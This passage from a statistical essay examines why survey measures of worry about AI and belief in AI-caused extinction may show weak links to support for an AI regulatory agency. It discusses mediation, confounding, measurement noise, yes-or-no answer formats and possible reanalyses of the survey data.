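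The earlier figures can illustrate this if extinction belief takes the place of worry. Its simple correlation with support is the sum of two parts:

0.30 = 0.075 + 0.55 × 0.41

If the diagram is right and nothing else influences these answers, the full effect of extinction belief is 0.30. About 0.225 of that passes through expected harm. The regression coefficient of 0.075 measures only the direct part, so it doesn't show that the belief hardly matters.

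Gloom about AI in general could also come first, leading people both to believe in extinction and to support an agency. Most of the 0.30 would then be misleading, and 0.075 would be the better estimate. Both accounts fit the same three correlations perfectly, so a survey that questions people once can't show which is right. Rohrer makes this point about education, intelligence and income measured at a single time.

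Even the direct part may be wrong if something else affects both expected harm and support for an agency. Suppose distrust of technology companies increases both. If two people expect equal harm from AI but only one thinks extinction is likely, the other must have a different reason for expecting harm, which may well be distrust of technology companies. Among people who expect equal harm, those who doubt extinction is likely would then tend to be more distrustful, and so more supportive of an agency. This would make extinction belief look less important than it is, and could even make its coefficient negative.

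The German survey on AI rules fits the idea that fear affects support through an intermediate step. Cremaschi and colleagues analyzed it with a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows that a computer program learns from the data. In their network, an arrow runs from fear that AI will become uncontrollable to the view that the European Union's rules aren't strict enough, and another runs from that view to support for legal requirements, but none runs directly from fear to support.

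Fear reportedly accounts for 87.7% of the variance in views on strictness but only 0.4% of the variance in support for legal requirements. The 87.7% is probably a share of the variation the model could predict, not of all the differences between people, because the published probabilities imply that fear explains only about 9% of the variation in whether people call the rules not strict enough.

The arrows also don't prove the order of events, because the researchers interviewed people only once and ruled out some arrow directions in advance. For example, people may fear that AI will become uncontrollable because they think the rules are weak.

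### Noise in single questions

Elsey and Moss measured each attitude with one question. Some of the variation in the answers will be noise, because people misread questions or choose almost at random between "a fair amount" and "a lot". Reliability is the share of variation that reflects real differences between people. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) puts reliability at about 0.4 for a typical single question in psychology, compared with 0.8 for a good scale of several questions.

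Researchers used simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days to show how controlling for an imprecise measure can leave a false association. Both rise in hot weather, and neither affects the other. Their correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, as it should. But controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, only reduced it to 0.33. When the researchers repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for these ratings left a false association 92% of the time.

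When two correlated predictors are noisy, the coefficient of the better-measured one includes part of the other's effect. Suppose that expected harm and worry each correlate at 0.5 with support and at 0.7 with each other, so they matter equally, each with a true coefficient of 0.29. If the harm question has a reliability of 0.8 and the worry question 0.4, the estimated coefficients will be 0.38 for harm and 0.17 for worry. A reader would conclude that harm matters more than twice as much as worry.

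Noise could therefore have hidden an effect of worry in April 2023 or created a false one. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend that researchers with only one question per attitude assume several possible reliabilities and see how the result changes. The table does this for the first invented example, assuming that the question about support has no noise. Correcting a correlation for noise means dividing it by the square root of the product of the two questions' reliabilities.

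| Reliability of expected harm | Reliability of worry | Corrected coefficient for worry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.02 |

A little noise in answers to the harm question is enough to account for worry's whole coefficient. More noise in answers to the worry question alone would make the regression underestimate that coefficient.

A larger sample only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often researchers would wrongly conclude that a predictor matters when the only problem is a measurement reliability of 0.4. The rate was 19% with 300 people, 48% with 3,000 and 76% with 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations in the larger studies. Bayesian models like Elsey and Moss's have the same problem unless they allow for measurement error.

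Noise is also a reason to doubt the clear results for the pause. Expected harm, worry and extinction belief each predicted support with the other two held fixed, but they may be three noisy measures of one attitude rather than three separate influences. Each would then predict support because it captures part of the attitude that the others miss. In an example from Westfall and Yarkoni, two measures of the same thing each have a reliability of 0.8, and the thing itself correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 people, researchers would find more than 65% of the time that both measures separately predict the outcome.

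### Few people at the top of the scale

If only very strong worry affects what people want, a regression can easily miss the effect. Suppose that the 7% of adults who worry a lot or more are 10 percentage points more likely than everyone else to support an agency, and that milder worry makes no difference. The correlation between worrying that much and supporting an agency would be only about 0.06.

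The difference between the 170 or so very worried respondents and everyone else would also be uncertain by about 7 points either way, compared with under 4 points for the difference between two equal halves of the sample.

A shortage of people at the top of the scale is a better explanation for the worry results than for the extinction results. About 22% of adults thought extinction within 50 years was at least moderately likely. That would be around 540 respondents, enough to estimate the difference between them and everyone else to within about 4 points. But the results for the agency were unclear for both attitudes, so the shortage can't be the main reason unless only the people most convinced that extinction is likely differ from everyone else.

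### Yes-or-no answers with a large majority

Unlike the question about a pause, Elsey and Moss's yes-or-no question about an agency didn't record how strongly people felt. Such questions lose more information when most people give the same answer.

If people's real support follows a bell curve and they say yes when it passes some threshold, their yes-or-no answers keep about 80% of its correlation with another attitude when opinion is evenly split. They keep about 72% when 77% say yes, as they did among people who took a side on the agency, and only 58% when 90% say yes, as in Germany.

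In the first invented example, a 77% majority would reduce the coefficient for expected harm from 0.41 to 0.29, which would still be easy to distinguish from zero in a sample of 2,444. Worry's coefficient would fall from 0.075 to 0.054, with an interval from about 0.01 to 0.10. If worry's association were even slightly weaker, the interval would include zero. This matches the April 2023 results.

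Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey provides a real example. They twice analyzed whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, first on the original seven-point scale and then as yes or no, with 5 or more counting as yes. The table compares people who saw AI as a risk with those who saw it as an opportunity. The two coefficients are in different units, but dividing each by its standard error shows how clearly it differs from zero. A ratio above about 2 is usually considered statistically significant.

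| | Seven-point answers | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for seeing AI as a risk | 0.634 | 0.528 |
| Standard error | 0.074 | 0.123 |
| Ratio with 14,239 respondents | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Approximate ratio with 2,444 respondents | 3.5 | 1.8 |

In a survey as small as Elsey and Moss's, the same association would probably be clear with graded answers but not with yes-or-no answers. The last row is only a rough guide because it rescales results from a weighted survey of seven countries.

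Some associations stayed about as clear or became clearer. The ratio for high education barely changed (9.1 and 9.5). The lower support among people who saw neither risk nor opportunity became clearer, as the size of its ratio rose from 3.0 to 6.0. Perceived risk, and perhaps worry, may affect how strongly people agree more than whether they agree.

The German results are harder to interpret because an intermediate step and the large majority in favor of legal requirements would explain about equally well why fear was not linked to support.

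### No evidence of an association, or evidence of none

An interval that includes zero doesn't always rule out an association large enough to matter. Suppose researchers decide in advance that a standardised coefficient below 0.10 is too small to matter. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.13, we can't tell whether worry has no association with support or one that matters. If it runs from −0.05 to 0.03, any association is too small to matter, at least under the model's assumptions. In the first invented example, a survey of 2,444 people would give the second interval if worry's simple correlation were 0.24.

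Elsey and Moss's unclear results for the agency therefore don't show that worry and extinction belief are irrelevant. Without the numerical intervals, nobody can tell whether the data rule out an association large enough to matter.

A clear result for one policy and an unclear result for the other do not show that the two associations differ. Suppose the coefficient for worry is 0.10 for the pause, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14, and 0.04 for the agency, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09. Only the interval for the pause excludes zero. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is 0.06, with an interval from about −0.004 to 0.124, which just includes zero.

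Westfall and Yarkoni criticise similar reasoning about two predictors of one outcome, in which researchers call one predictor better because only that one is statistically significant. They calculate that this could lead to a false conclusion more than half of the time. The correct approach is to test the difference directly, but Elsey and Moss describe no such test for the two policies.

### Analyses that could tell the causes apart

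Elsey and Moss published the adjusted associations and a figure with the simple rank correlations between all the answers about AI, but they describe no models in between. The easiest step would be to add the other predictors in stages, as Bullock and colleagues did. For the agency, this means reporting the coefficient for worry alone, then with demographic controls, then with extinction belief, and finally with expected harm. Overlap and overcontrol don't explain the weak association if worry hardly predicts support even alone, but they probably do if worry clearly predicts support until expected harm is added. Rohrer similarly advises researchers to report results under several plausible sets of assumptions instead of defending a single model.

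To separate overlap from overcontrol, researchers need to know which attitude came first. They could interview the same people repeatedly, or change one belief experimentally and see whether the others also change. To test the effect of the answer format, they could randomly assign half of the respondents to answer the question about the agency on a graded scale and the other half to answer only yes or no.

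Asking several questions about each attitude would reduce the noise. If one question has a reliability of 0.4, the average of four similar questions has a reliability of 4 × 0.4 / (1 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.73. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of support for military AI in nine countries, measured perceived benefits and perceived risks with four questions each. The benefits included economic growth and better management of crises, and the risks ranged from economic to existential. Separate scales let people score high on both. A study of what predicts support for a pause or an agency, however, would need a separate scale for extinction.

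Better measurement also greatly reduces the number of respondents researchers need. Westfall and Yarkoni simulated models that account for measurement error in a control variable that overlaps heavily with the predictor of interest. For an 80% chance of detecting a small separate association (a partial correlation of 0.1), researchers needed about 800 people if the control was measured perfectly, 1,600 if its reliability was 0.8, and tens of thousands if its reliability was 0.4.

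Some of this work can be done without a new survey, because the answers that Bullock and colleagues analyzed are openly available on Mendeley Data. Anyone could separate the statement about extinction from the three about other harms and see how well each predicts support for slowing AI.

The coefficient for extinction should be compared with about 0.17, not just with zero. The published reliability and correlations imply that the extinction statement would get a coefficient of that size if all four statements were interchangeable measures of one attitude, while the average of the other three would get 0.46. With 1,099 respondents, the interval for extinction would run from about 0.10 to 0.25. Only a coefficient well above 0.17 would suggest that extinction belief matters more than it would as one of four measures of general fear, and one near zero would suggest that it matters less.

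Researchers could test the effect of the answer format in the same data by converting the seven-point answers about government regulation that slows AI to yes or no, then checking whether the association with extinction belief becomes unclear. They could also test whether extinction belief predicts support for bans better than it predicts support for slowing AI. Bullock and colleagues already used a suitable method, seemingly unrelated regressions, which fits the models for two policies together and accounts for the same people answering both questions. But their measures include neither daily worry nor an FDA-style agency, so a reanalysis could test the statistical explanations but could not settle what explains the April 2023 result.
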